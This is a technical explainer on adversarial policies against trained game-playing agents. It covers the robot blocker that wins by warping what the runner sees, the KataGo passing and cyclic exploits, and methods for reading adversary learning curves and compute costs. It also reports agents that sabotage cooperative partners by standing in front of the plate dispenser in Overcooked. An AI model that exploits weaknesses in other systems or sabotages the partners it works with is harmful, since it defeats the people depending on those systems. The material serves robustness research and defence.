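No choice of ratings can fit the four results, because the gap between the adversary and the normal blocker changes sign. Against the sighted runner, the adversary's odds of winning are about seven times the normal blocker's. With the same advantage against the masked runner, it would win 96% of its games. It wins about 1%, and its odds are some 350 times lower than the normal blocker's. Rounding in the 1% figure affects the size of the second gap but not its sign, because any win rate below 78% would make the gap negative.

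The same four results also form a cycle. The adversary beats the sighted runner, the sighted runner beats the normal blocker in 53% of games, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. The 53% result is the least certain, since it is only about two standard errors above an even score. The rating calculation does not have this problem because it does not require any robot to win more than half its games.

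Gleave and colleagues found the result surprising because such games seem transitive: professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Their adversary beats the victim more often than the normal blocker does, but it almost never stops a runner that cannot see it.

### What the controls in the robot study rule out

The results with the masked victim rule out that the adversary wins by getting in the way. If it were blocking or tripping the runner, hiding its position would not help the runner and would probably hurt. Masking lowers the runner's win rate against the normal blocker from 53% to 22%, but raises it against the adversary from 14% to 99%. The adversary's success therefore depends on what the runner sees. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but less clear pattern in the other games. They suggest that observing more of the opponent helps in ordinary play but gives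 an adversary more to manipulate, whereas an ideal reasoner would never do worse with extra information.

The random and motionless robots each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strange behavior alone cannot explain the adversary's 86% win rate. The motionless robot applied no force at its joints, so it presumably collapsed. If so, lying on the floor is not enough to beat the runner, and the adversary's particular posture matters.

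The control is less informative in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless robots won 30% to 50% of games. Some of these wins may come from missed shots. The adversary has to score well above both these controls and the normal opponent to show that training found something an arbitrary opponent would not.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the victim's activations, the intermediate values that its policy network computes, as 128 numbers at each time step. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent and used it to measure how probable the activations were in games against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations, and those produced by the random robot were only slightly more probable. Other normal opponents mostly produced activations nearly as probable as those from fresh games against the original one.

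These measurements are evidence against the adversary being just an ordinary blocker with better technique, since the victim's network responds to it very differently. They do not show that unusual activations cause the losses. The random robot produced activations almost as unusual but hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass or sumo. In Sumo Humans, unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random robot's, so a strong player with a new style could too. The experiment with the masked victim provides better evidence because it changes what the victim can see and measures the effect on the result.

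### The original attacks on KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network available at the time of their main experiments and found two exploits. The pass-adversary gets the victim to end the game too early, and the cyclic-adversary captures a large ring of the victim's stones. Search effort in the table is in visits, the number of positions a program examines per move, and training compute is in days of work by one V100 graphics processor.

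| | Pass-adversary | Cyclic-adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's search | None | 4,096 visits |
| Adversary's win rate | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Adversary's training compute | 20.4 GPU-days | 2,223 GPU-days |
| Share of the victim's training compute | 0.13% | 14.0% |
| Adversary's training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million |

KataGo trained for at least 15,881 GPU-days and 56.6 million games. The cyclic-adversary used 14% of that compute but played less than 2% as many games, because it trained partly against a victim that searched heavily, and those games take more compute to generate. Both adversaries searched only 600 visits per move. The cyclic-adversary won 72% of 50 games against a victim with 10 million visits, so deeper search cannot explain its wins.

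The amount of training compute is strong evidence that the pass-adversary exploits a weakness rather than playing better, but it is weaker evidence for the cyclic-adversary. An early version of KataGo defeated ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program, after only 513 GPU-days of training. The cyclic-adversary was trained with more than four times that compute, so it could have become an excellent Go player. Ruling this out requires testing it against a third player.

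One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. The pass-adversary lost by a huge margin, and the cyclic-adversary lost by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put the cyclic-adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The adversaries can thus beat KataGo yet lose to a beginner who would lose to KataGo.

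In the human games, the adversary chose its moves by predicting that its opponents would reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model of the humans might have helped it, but doubt that it would have won many more games, because the adversaries also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

Earlier versions of KataGo can also serve as the third player. Late in its training, the pass-adversary won nearly every game against the latest network playing without search, but only about 22% against a weaker network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. A generally strong player would have done better against the weaker network than against the latest one.

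The cyclic-adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of search. More visits did not help and may have reduced its win rate, whereas KataGo grows steadily stronger with more visits. An adversary that won by reading the game more deeply than its victim should also benefit from extra search.

Wang and colleagues also tried simple programs that play random moves, fill the edge of the board, spiral inwards or mirror the opponent, which are the nearest equivalent to the random and motionless robots. The edge program won 45% of its games as White against the latest network without search, mostly because White receives bonus points for moving second. None of the programs did well once the victim searched with at least four visits. The older network without search lost every game to both the edge program and the random one. Beating that network therefore did not require a complicated exploit, but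 the cyclic-adversary had to find something that these programs did not.

### Whether the passing trick is only a matter of scoring

The pass-adversary builds a secure area in one corner and leaves scattered stones elsewhere. Human players would agree that most of these stones were dead, remove them and give KataGo the win. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, dead stones stay on the board during scoring, and a stray enemy stone can stop a player from counting the surrounding area as territory. KataGo passes while far ahead by human standards, the adversary passes too, and the adversary wins.

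Some observers therefore suspected that KataGo was following human conventions and that the attack merely exploited a mismatch in the rules. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. KataGo had also trained on the rules used, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. In 250 games against the pass-adversary, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's final move, its network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

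This reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake under the rules of the experiment, but not whether the mistake reveals anything beyond one unusual way of ending a game. To test this, Wang and colleagues barred the program from passing until all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory that the opponent could not take, then repeated the attack. The modified victim was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when neither used search. The pass-adversary lost every game against the modified victim.

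The repeated attack produced the cyclic-adversary, which won all 1,048 games when the modified victim played without search and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits. The adversary gets the victim to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. The victim usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. Losing such a large group is also disastrous under human scoring, so the objection to the passing trick does not apply.

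Changing the victim could also have created the weakness that the cyclic-adversary found. In some positions, both players should pass because whoever moves first loses stones. The modified victim is not allowed to pass there, and another adversary learned to exploit this but lost to the original KataGo. The cyclic-adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original at 4,096 visits, so its exploit does not depend on the passing restriction.

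People can use the exploit too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a program. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Learning one strategy could not have made the expert stronger than a superhuman program at Go in general, so the wins are further evidence of a specific weakness. KataGo's developers have since trained it on positions that arise from the exploit.

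### Cooperative games and sabotage

All these tests depend on the adversary gaining when the victim loses. In a cooperative game the players share a reward, and an attacker can lower it by refusing to play. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative game. We can therefore learn little about the victim from a low joint score against an adversary.

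Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this behaviour self-sabotage. In a small example similar to one of theirs, two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The adversary can also refuse to play, which costs both players 1. An adversary that aims to minimise the victim's reward will always refuse. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so the attack cannot distinguish a good victim from a bad one.

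Their solution is to allow only rational adversaries. An adversary's policy $\pi_\alpha$ counts as rational if it is a best response to at least one policy $\pi'$ that a partner could play:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U_\nu(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\alpha \in BR(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi',$$

where $U_\nu$ is the victim's expected reward and $BR$ is the set of best responses. Refusing is never a best response in the example, because matching or failing to match always pays more. Choosing right is a best response to a partner who chooses right, so it remains available. Against a victim that always chooses left, it gives a score of 0 and exposes a weakness that the victim can correct. By choosing each side half the time, the victim would guarantee itself 0.5 against any rational partner.

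In a zero-sum game the restriction has no effect, because the policy that minimises the victim's reward also maximises the adversary's own and so is already a best response to the victim.

Checking this condition directly for a neural network is difficult, so Lauffer and colleagues enforce it through training. Their method, Rational Policy Gradient, adds a third agent called a manipulator. Each round of training works as follows:

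1. The adversary plays with the manipulator in a separate copy of the game and learns to maximise their shared reward.
2. The algorithm estimates how a change in the manipulator's play would alter what the adversary learns.
3. The manipulator changes its play so that the adversary it trains will score badly with the real victim.

Lauffer and colleagues train the adversary to cooperate with a partner, the manipulator, whose habits conflict with the victim's. The adversary never trains to lower the score. It does a small share of its training with the victim, so that it does not fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar. The researchers discard the manipulator once training ends.

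One test of the method used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together. In a cramped kitchen, a self-play victim scored 240 with its usual partner but only 4.6 with the adversary. The victim had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Moving anticlockwise is sensible with a partner who does the same, so the low score reveals a rigid habit in the victim.

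Unlike the adversary, agents from two earlier training methods, which reward pairs for cooperating badly with other pairs, sabotaged unfamiliar partners in the same kitchen. They stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the partner could not finish a dish. Their scores with unfamiliar partners were about 1 or 2, similar to the adversary's 4.6, so the score alone would not distinguish sabotage from the adversary's behavior.

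In a coin-collecting game called STORM, the victims' scores depended heavily on the choice of attack. The players earn a reward when they meet with coins of the same colour, and in this version they could not see each other's position. An ordinary adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, even for victims that the rational attacks barely affected. The basic rational attack left the self-play victim with 0.96, close to its training score of 0.98. The victim's score fell to 0.16 under another version of the rational attack, which trains an additional partner to work with the adversary and rewards the adversary for the difference between this partner's score and the victim's.

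The additional partner serves much the same purpose as the third player in Go. If it does well with the adversary while the victim does badly, cooperation was possible and the victim failed to achieve it. This comparison is useful even for an attack designed to be rational, because Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their training always produces a rational adversary.

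## Reading the adversary's learning curve against a fixed victim

A final win rate shows how well an adversary did, but not how much training it needed or whether it was still improving at the end, so researchers also plot the adversary's score during training. Since the victim's policy stays fixed, any rise or fall in the curve comes from a change in the adversary or from chance.

### The axes, the baseline and the band

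The horizontal axis usually shows how many time steps the adversary has trained for, and the vertical axis shows the adversary's average return or win rate against the victim. The baseline score is a horizontal line because the self-play opponent and the victim have both stopped learning. Researchers usually draw this line without an error band, although a measured baseline has sampling error too. An adversary whose curve runs just above the line may therefore not actually outperform the baseline.

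The shaded band around the curve means something different in each of the main studies. In the last row, a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at one point in training.

| Study | Line | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Median of five adversaries against one victim | Lowest and highest of the five |
| Czempin and Gleave | Mean of 15 adversaries, three against each of five victims | 95% confidence interval |
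| Wang and colleagues | One adversary | 95% confidence interval from 50 games per checkpoint |

The band in the robot study covers all five training runs, so it shows how much the result depends on luck in training. It is still a rough guide, because a sixth adversary trained the same way would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside it at any given point. Each of the six would be equally likely to score highest or lowest there.

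A confidence interval for the mean is usually narrower than the spread of the runs and shrinks as researchers add more of them, so many individual adversaries can fall outside it. The band in the Go study reflects only chance in the game results, so it doesn't show how a second adversary, trained from a different random start, would have done. If a checkpoint wins 25 of its 50 games, the interval runs from about 36% to 64%, and if it wins all 50, from about 93% to 100%.

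### Crossing time, final height and plateaus

The crossing time is the amount of training after which the adversary's score first exceeds the baseline score:

$$t_{\text{cross}} = \min\{\,t : v(\hat\pi_\alpha^{(t)}, \pi_\nu) > v(\pi_o, \pi_\nu)\,\},$$

where $\hat\pi_\alpha^{(t)}$ is the adversary after $t$ steps. It measures how cheaply an attacker can find a weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use a similar idea as one of their definitions of robustness: training an adversary that can defeat the victim should take a large amount of compute.

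Noise makes adversaries appear to cross the baseline too early. Suppose an adversary's true win rate stays at 45%, the baseline is 50%, and each checkpoint plays 50 games. Each checkpoint has about a 20% chance of scoring above the baseline by luck. After ten checkpoints, the chance that at least one has done so is nearly 90%. It is safer to wait until several checkpoints in a row exceed the baseline, or until the whole confidence interval lies above it. Some adversaries never cross the baseline, and leaving them out of an average crossing time makes the victims look easier to beat than they are.

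The curve's final height minus the baseline is the attack's gain at the end of training, so it depends on when training stopped. After KataGo's developers had added positions from the cyclic exploit to its training, Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against an updated network. The adversary was winning 47% of games against the network searching 4,096 visits per move when a conference deadline ended the run. The curve was still rising, and the researchers roughly extrapolated that the win rate would be above 90% at about 10,000 GPU-days, compared with the 1,155 they had used.

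A table of final scores also omits the crossing time. *Reinforcement Learning* tests Street Fighter agents trained with a method in which each player learns separately with PPO. Over three seeds, it reports an exploitability of 0.96 ± 0.03 for one side of the screen and 0.91 ± 0.03 for the other. The attackers clearly succeeded, but a victim beaten after one million steps could have the same score as one beaten after fifty million.

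A plateau means that further training has stopped raising the score. The curve looks the same whether the adversary is close to a best response or stuck in a local optimum. Gleave and colleagues stopped at 20 million steps because further training brought little improvement, but a different method might have reached a higher score.

A win rate can also flatten near 100% or 0% while the adversary is still learning. The pass-adversary's winning margin kept growing when it was already winning nearly every game against KataGo without search, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it was still learning. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the cyclic-adversary won almost no games for most of its training, but its losing margin slowly shrank before its win rate rose sharply. Plotting the score margin beside the win rate can reveal this progress.

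### How an average can hide weak victims

An average return near zero in a symmetric game might mean that the adversaries and victims are evenly matched, or that large wins and large losses cancel out. The table below uses invented returns for five victims, each attacked by three adversaries. Both columns contain the same 15 numbers, with a mean of +10.

| Victim | Returns if the victims differ | Returns if the training runs differ |
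|---|---|---|
| A | 420, 380, 400 | 420, −210, −240 |
| B | 310, 290, 300 | 380, −190, −260 |
| C | −210, −190, −200 | 400, −200, −250 |
| D | −240, −260, −250 | 310, 290, −190 |
| E | −190, −210, −200 | 300, −210, −200 |

In the middle column, every adversary easily beats victims A and B, and none beats the other three. In the right-hand column, at least one adversary beats each victim, so all five have a weakness, but most adversaries fail to find it. The average curve would end at the same height in both cases.

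The confidence band might not distinguish them either. If a researcher treats the 15 returns as independent, the 95% interval for the mean is roughly −150 to 170 in both columns. But three attacks on one victim are not independent if some victims are easier to beat than others. If the researcher instead uses one average per victim, the interval for the middle column widens to about −380 to 400. With only five victims, a few unusually weak or strong ones can therefore determine the average, however many adversaries attack each.

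The point at which an average curve crosses zero is also hard to interpret, because two adversaries that win by a lot can pull the average above zero while most of the others are still losing. Plotting all 15 curves, or at least giving the share of adversaries above the baseline, would avoid this problem.

### Self-play victims in Laser Tag and Simple Push

Czempin and Gleave trained five self-play victims for 25 million steps, then trained three adversaries against each victim for 50 million. In earlier work, researchers had trained victims for only 3 million steps in Laser Tag and 625,000 in Simple Push. Czempin and Gleave trained the adversaries for twice as long as the victims so that the learning curves would show what an attacker could do with more compute.

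Laser Tag is a symmetric light-beam game in which obstacles block the beams and each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to each side and two behind. The average adversary's return passed the threshold of zero after fewer than 15 million steps, less than 60% of the victim's training, and began to fall after about 20 million steps.

The wide confidence band indicates that results varied greatly, and Czempin and Gleave report that only some victims were robust. In the workshop version of their paper, the average curves fit on an axis from −400 to 400, but the confidence bands need one that reaches down to −1,000. The average crossing time therefore doesn't describe a typical victim.

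Simple Push has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the real target. The aggressor earns more when it is close to the target and the defender is far away, and the defender receives the negative of that reward. An adversary can play either role, so "aggressor" does not mean "adversary" and "defender" does not mean "victim". The threshold is the final return of the self-play opponent in the same role.

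In the original game, the adversaries failed to beat this threshold in either role. Czempin and Gleave then added a channel through which each agent could send the other one of a fixed set of tokens at each step. The messages affected neither movement nor reward, so an optimal player would ignore them, but they gave the adversary something with which to confuse a less than optimal victim. With 50 tokens, the results were as follows:

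| Adversary plays | Victim plays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Aggressor | Almost twice the baseline return after 25 million steps |
| Aggressor | Defender | About 20 million steps to match the baseline, and only slightly above it after 50 million |

The difference is probably because the aggressor has to watch the defender to learn which landmark is the target, so a defender can mislead the aggressor through its movements. The defender already knows the target and has less need to watch its opponent.

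The difference between the adversary's return and the baseline is a better measure of the gain than the ratio in the first row ("almost twice"). Adding the same constant to every return would change the ratio without affecting play, but the difference would stay the same.

In a small test of channel sizes, attacks succeeded with 50 or more tokens and failed with fewer than 25. Larger channels also made training slower and less stable. The first result fits the suggestion of Gleave and colleagues that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe, although both games have far fewer dimensions than the robot contests. The crossing time therefore depends on channel size, which has no effect on good play.

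### Victims trained against a population

Czempin and Gleave also trained hardened victims against a population of $n$ opponents. The opponents had the same network design and the same goal, and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between two steps:

1. Each opponent trains against a fixed copy of the victim.
2. The victim trains against fixed copies of all the opponents.

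The reasoning is that a new adversary learns much as these opponents did, so its strategy will probably resemble one the victim has already met. With enough varied opponents, it may also be easier for the victim to learn a generally sound policy than to memorise a separate answer to each.

The Laser Tag experiments used populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. The average adversary took longer to pass zero against victims trained with these populations than against self-play victims. This time generally rose with population size, though the results were noisy. Against victims trained with 80 opponents, it was almost double the time against self-play victims. The differences between the larger populations were smaller.

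The order reversed later in training, when adversaries that continued to train began to beat the population-trained victims on average and the average return against self-play victims fell. A researcher who stopped early would judge the population-trained victims to be more robust, while one who looked only at the scores after 50 million steps would conclude the opposite. The curve's crossing time and final height measure different things here, so neither can replace the other.

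Simple Push showed no such reversal. Population training hardened the aggressor, the weaker role, and adversaries played the defender against it. After 25 million steps, they earned about as much as the baseline, which is what an ordinary self-play opponent earns against a self-play victim. Adversaries attacking self-play victims had earned almost twice that. The adversaries facing hardened victims needed at least as much training as those victims to exceed the baseline, and after 50 million steps they were only slightly above it.

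The populations in Simple Push had two, four, eight or 16 opponents, and all sizes worked equally well. Czempin and Gleave therefore averaged the curves of all 60 adversaries. They suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, so two opponents cover most of them, while Laser Tag allows more variation. They also raise the possibility that a victim needs very little variety in training to learn to cope with the token channel.

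### Whether the decline comes from the victim or the training

Czempin and Gleave interpret the late decline against self-play victims in two ways. In the workshop version of their paper, they describe self-play as more robust against attackers that train for longer. In the later version, they keep this description but add that the decline suggests unstable adversary training. They point out that the spread between adversaries attacking self-play victims grew over time and was smaller for population-trained victims.

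The decline must come from the adversaries, because the victims were frozen. An attacker who saves a checkpoint of the adversary after 20 million steps can still use that checkpoint after 50 million, and it will do as well as it did before. The best checkpoint sets the lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so later training can raise the bound but never lower it.

The victims may still influence how stable the training is. If an adversary has to play in one precise way to exploit a victim, a small update to the adversary's network could lose the exploit. Against a victim with a broader weakness, the adversary would still win after most small updates. The workshop version mentions that adversaries deteriorated against "some strong victims", which would fit this explanation, but the average curves are not enough to test it.

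The average could also fall without any successful adversary getting worse. Returns in Laser Tag can go far below zero, so adversaries that had never beaten their victims could pull the average down by losing by larger margins. This would still be a failure of training, because those adversaries could have kept their earlier policies, but it would not mean that weaknesses found earlier had disappeared.

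The 15 individual curves would help settle the matter. If all three adversaries did badly against some victims at every stage, those victims were at least consistently hard for this attack. If one adversary won against a victim while the other two collapsed, the victim was weak and the training unreliable. Playing new games with each adversary's best checkpoint would also help, because a clear win would confirm that the adversary later lost skill.

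Restarting from the best checkpoints with smaller updates could test whether large updates caused the decline. If they did, the restarted adversaries should keep their scores. Training more adversaries against each victim would show how often scores collapse. Three per victim is too few, because an attack that succeeds 30% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 34% of cases. The decline in the published curves is better evidence of unstable training than of robust victims. Some self-play victims may well be robust too, but the evidence for that has to come from victims that no checkpoint could beat.

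An adversary's win rate can fall for reasons unrelated to the victim. When Wang and colleagues retrained their cyclic-adversary for Go, a program that shuffled the training data crashed after 81 million steps. The adversary then trained repeatedly on the same data, and its win rate was unstable until about 120 million steps, after which it recovered. If the run had ended during the unstable period, the victim would have looked harder to beat than it was.

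### Training steps and total compute

Adversary steps are a natural unit for the horizontal axis when measuring how much access to the victim an attacker needs. The crossing time can then be compared with the number of steps used to train the victim.

But the victim's own steps leave out what its opponents cost. A victim with $n$ opponents that each train as long as it does requires

$$(n+1) \times 25 \text{ million}$$

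steps in total. That is 525 million for $n=20$ and 2,025 million for $n=80$, although the victim itself trains for 25 million in both cases. In return for 2,000 million additional steps, the average crossing time rose by less than 15 million. The defence therefore cost over 130 extra steps for every extra step it demanded of the attacker.

The same calculation gives a much lower percentage for the population-trained victims because they had so much more training. If the adversary crosses the baseline in under 30 million steps, it has used less than 1.5% of the total training behind the victim, compared with less than 60% for self-play, even though it needed more steps than it did against the self-play victim. A low percentage therefore does not always mean a weak victim, so it is useful to report the number of steps the attack took as well.

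Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training the defence requires is often acceptable. A defender can limit how often outsiders play against the victim, for example by offering it only through an online service, and many attackers have few resources. The population of opponents can also sometimes be small. In Simple Push, where two opponents were enough, the defence takes three times as much training. Self-play in that game already trains a separate policy for each role, so the ratio is three to two when the steps of every policy are counted.

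They also say that more self-play usually doesn't help once an agent has converged, whereas population training lets the defender make use of extra compute. But their self-play victims all stopped training at 25 million steps, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods at equal total compute.

How these compute requirements grow in larger games is uncertain. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on a form of fictitious play, describes population methods as computationally demanding, sensitive to how the adversaries are tuned and subject to diminishing returns as populations grow. Czempin and Gleave think the diminishing returns in earlier work by Vinitsky and colleagues may have arisen partly because the opponents shared a fixed number of training steps, so each one trained less in a larger population. Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent the full number of steps, which avoids this problem but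 causes the factor of $n+1$. They expect the number of opponents needed to depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many states.

The attacker's training can also be undercounted. Gleave and colleagues trained five robot adversaries per victim, but the figure of less than 3% of the victim's time steps counts only one of them. Training all five took 100 million steps, or between 7% and 15% of the victim's training, not counting the search for good settings. For a fair comparison, the attacker's total should include every run from which the researchers picked the best adversary.

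In Go, the number of steps is a poor guide to compute because a victim that searches more takes longer to choose each move. Wang and colleagues used four types of graphics processor and converted their time into V100 GPU-days, according to how quickly each type generated games. They estimated KataGo's total from the 6,730 GPU-days recorded for part of its training, scaling this up by the amount of data used later. The later games probably took more compute to generate, so the resulting 15,881 GPU-days should be a low estimate, and the cyclic-adversary's true share of the compute may be below 14%.

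Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against a hardened version of KataGo. After 500 GPU-days, it won over 60% of games against the victim playing at 256 visits. Extending the attack to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the compute, mostly because each training game required more of it. A crossing time in GPU-days therefore depends on both how hard the exploit is to find and how much compute it takes to run the victim. An attacker needs compute for both, but only the difficulty of finding the exploit reflects how well the victim plays.

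The choice of unit can also change a comparison between victims. Wang and colleagues tested their unchanged cyclic-adversary against successive KataGo networks of three designs, all learning from the same pool of games. The horizontal axis of the resulting curve shows the victim's training, so a falling line means the victim is learning to beat that adversary. When they plotted the results against how much data each network had seen, rather than the number of learning steps, the three designs improved at roughly the same rate.

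### When the victim changes during training

A new adversary loses almost every game against a strong Go program and learns little from its defeats. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a series of victims of increasing strength. The cyclic-adversary trained first against an early KataGo network without search, then against later networks up to the strongest. The victim was then given search, with two visits per move, then four, and so on up to 131,072.

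The adversary moved to the next victim when its win rate passed 50%, or 75% once the strongest network was using at least two visits. A plot of its win rate against the current victim would therefore have a sawtooth shape. Suppose it reaches 75% against 512 visits and then wins only 55% of its first games against 1,024. The 20-point drop reflects a harder victim, not a loss of skill. Vertical lines on the published charts mark each change of victim.

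To measure progress independently of the curriculum, Wang and colleagues also tested each checkpoint against the same four victims: an early network, one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the strongest network with and without search. All four used the restriction on passing. Because these victims stay fixed, a fall in the learning curve against one of them shows that the adversary has become less effective against that victim.

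This happened with the early network. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat the two later networks without search, but its win rate against the early one had begun to fall. A Go expert on the team examined sample games and found that the adversary now gave up most of the board to set a trap around one large group. The early network often escaped by making simple defensive moves, apparently without seeing the trap. The adversary had switched to an attack that worked better against its current victims than its old one, and had not become worse overall.

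The adversary still won hardly any games at this stage against the strongest network with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps it was mostly using the cyclic attack, but it continued to do poorly against search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million steps. The expert attributed this to early traps that closed too quickly, which let a searching victim detect the coming capture. The adversary learned only later to induce the decisive mistake more moves before the capture. Someone who had stopped after 400 million steps would have seen a long flat line near zero and might have concluded that search protected the victim.

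The same run looks very different when plotted against compute instead of training steps. The win rate against a victim using 4,096 visits rose in roughly the last tenth of the training steps, but it had already reached 65% after 750 GPU-days, a third of the total. After 1,206 GPU-days it was 94%, and the remaining 1,017, almost half of the total, raised it by less than two points. The adversary may have kept improving during this plateau, because it spent much of that time facing victims that searched far more than 4,096 visits, and a test at 4,096 can't measure its progress against them.

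### Choosing a checkpoint

Because an adversary's win rate rises and falls during training, researchers often report the best checkpoint instead of the last. An attacker would do the same, but the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50% and play 50 games each, the highest measured win rate will average about 63%.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint from the curve and then measure it in new games. In this example, the apparent gain would disappear because the checkpoint's expected score in new games is 50%. Wang and colleagues chose their strongest cyclic-adversary from a curve with 50 games per checkpoint. They then used at least 1,000 games for each win rate they reported against the strongest network, both without search and with 4,096 visits. An attacker that stops as soon as it crosses the baseline should also be measured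 in new games, since a lucky set of games can trigger the stop.

New games correct only for luck in the evaluation, not for the advantage of picking the best of several training runs.

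## Reading both curves when attacker and victim train in turn

Developers can also harden a victim by letting it learn from the attack. The victim trains against the current adversary, then the adversary trains against the updated victim, and they alternate for as many rounds as the budget allows. Each side then has a learning curve, but these curves are harder to read than those against a fixed victim, because a rise in the adversary's score over several rounds may mean a better adversary or a worse victim.

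### Why the two curves mirror each other

In a zero-sum game, the victim's return is the negative of the adversary's, so the second curve is the first reflected across zero and adds no information. Win rates likewise mirror each other around 50% if a draw counts as half a win. The curves no longer mirror each other when the rewards are not opposites. In the cooperative games that Lauffer and colleagues studied, for example, an adversary that sabotages the task lowers both curves.

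Let $\alpha_t$ and $\nu_t$ be the adversary and the victim after round $t$. If the adversary trains first in each round, its score changes by

$$v(\alpha_{t+1}, \nu_{t+1}) - v(\alpha_t, \nu_t) = \underbrace{[v(\alpha_{t+1}, \nu_t) - v(\alpha_t, \nu_t)]}_{\text{adversary's gain}} - \underbrace{[v(\alpha_{t+1}, \nu_t) - v(\alpha_{t+1}, \nu_{t+1})]}_{\text{victim's gain}}.$$

A curve with one point per round shows only the difference between the adversary's gain and the victim's. If the adversary gains 30 percentage points and the victim then wins back 30, the curve is as flat as if neither had learned anything.

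If both curves are flat, the agents may be making no progress. Both sides may also be improving equally, so that each new version would beat the opponents of earlier rounds. If a single rating described each player's strength, both ratings could rise by 500 points without moving the curves. The remaining possibility is cycling, where each side keeps learning to beat its current opponent but forgets how to beat earlier ones. The agents then change constantly without becoming harder to exploit.

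### Rock-paper-scissors agents that win every round

Suppose a victim always plays rock and an adversary always plays scissors. They train in turn, and each learns the best response to the other's current move.

| Phase | Who trains | Opponent's fixed move | Move learned | Learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adversary | Rock | Paper | −1 to +1 |
| 2 | Victim | Paper | Scissors | −1 to +1 |
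| 3 | Adversary | Scissors | Rock | −1 to +1 |
| 4 | Victim | Rock | Paper | −1 to +1 |
| 5 | Adversary | Paper | Scissors | −1 to +1 |
| 6 | Victim | Scissors | Rock | −1 to +1 |

Every phase starts with the learner losing all its games and ends with it winning all of them. After six phases both agents are back where they began. Each agent produced along the way plays only one move, so exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game, after every phase.

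The plotted curve would swing between −1 and +1. If both sides learn equally fast, a researcher who averages the curve over whole rounds will get a flat line at zero, and could easily mistake it for a balanced contest between two good players.

Such cycles are less likely if agents also train against old opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that fictitious self-play, which samples all past versions equally, can waste many games on opponents that are now much too weak. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead chooses an opponent according to the agent's win rate $x$ against it. A weight of $(1-x)^p$ favours opponents the agent loses to, and a weight of $x(1-x)$ favours opponents of similar strength.

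This choice also affects the training curve. Suppose an agent beats three past opponents in 90%, 50% and 10% of games. If it meets them equally often, its average win rate is 50%. With a weight of $1-x$, it meets them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of its games, and the average drops to 29%, which lowers the curve by 21 points even though the agent is no weaker.

### Alternating training in You Shall Not Pass

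Robots that learn gradually can also go round in circles. Earlier work on You Shall Not Pass, the game in which a blocker tries to stop a runner, had already produced the following results:

1. A newly trained blocker beats the original runner.
2. A runner retrained against both this blocker and the normal one beats the new blocker.
3. A second new blocker beats the retrained runner.
4. The original runner beats the second new blocker.

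These four policies form a loop, so the retraining replaced one weakness with another. A runner retrained against only the new blocker did even worse, because it lost the ability to play against the normal one.

In an internship project, a researcher tried to break out of this pattern by training the two sides in alternating bursts that grew exponentially longer, with one side frozen while the other trained. Ordinary joint training updates both agents at every iteration, which leaves each little time to learn a good response to the other. The researcher tried three sets of opponents for the victim, a runner.

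| Runner's opponents | What happened to the rewards |
|---|---|
| One adversary | They oscillated, generally rising for whichever side was training, and did not converge |
| One adversary and the frozen normal blocker | They rose and fell at first, then settled |
| Five adversaries and the frozen normal blocker | The runner sometimes failed to improve even during its own bursts, and was losing at the end |

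In training runs that included the normal blocker, the runner faced it in half of its episodes, so with five adversaries, each appeared in only 10%. The researcher attributed the collapse to the runner having to defend against six different policies with a network no larger than any one opponent's. This variant also added an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour, so the number of opponents may not have been the only cause.

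The settled rewards in the middle row show only that the runner and its adversary, continuing from their current weights with the same algorithm, had stopped finding ways to improve against each other. The original runner and blocker had reached a similar state in self-play, and that did not protect the runner from the adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained from scratch.

The researcher set three conditions for a good defence. The runner should do about as well as before against the normal blocker, beat every adversary found so far, and lose little when a new adversary trains against it for a reasonable time. The reward against the frozen normal blocker is evidence about the first condition, because that opponent never changes. The reward against the current adversary doesn't test the other two, because it leaves out earlier adversaries and any new one.

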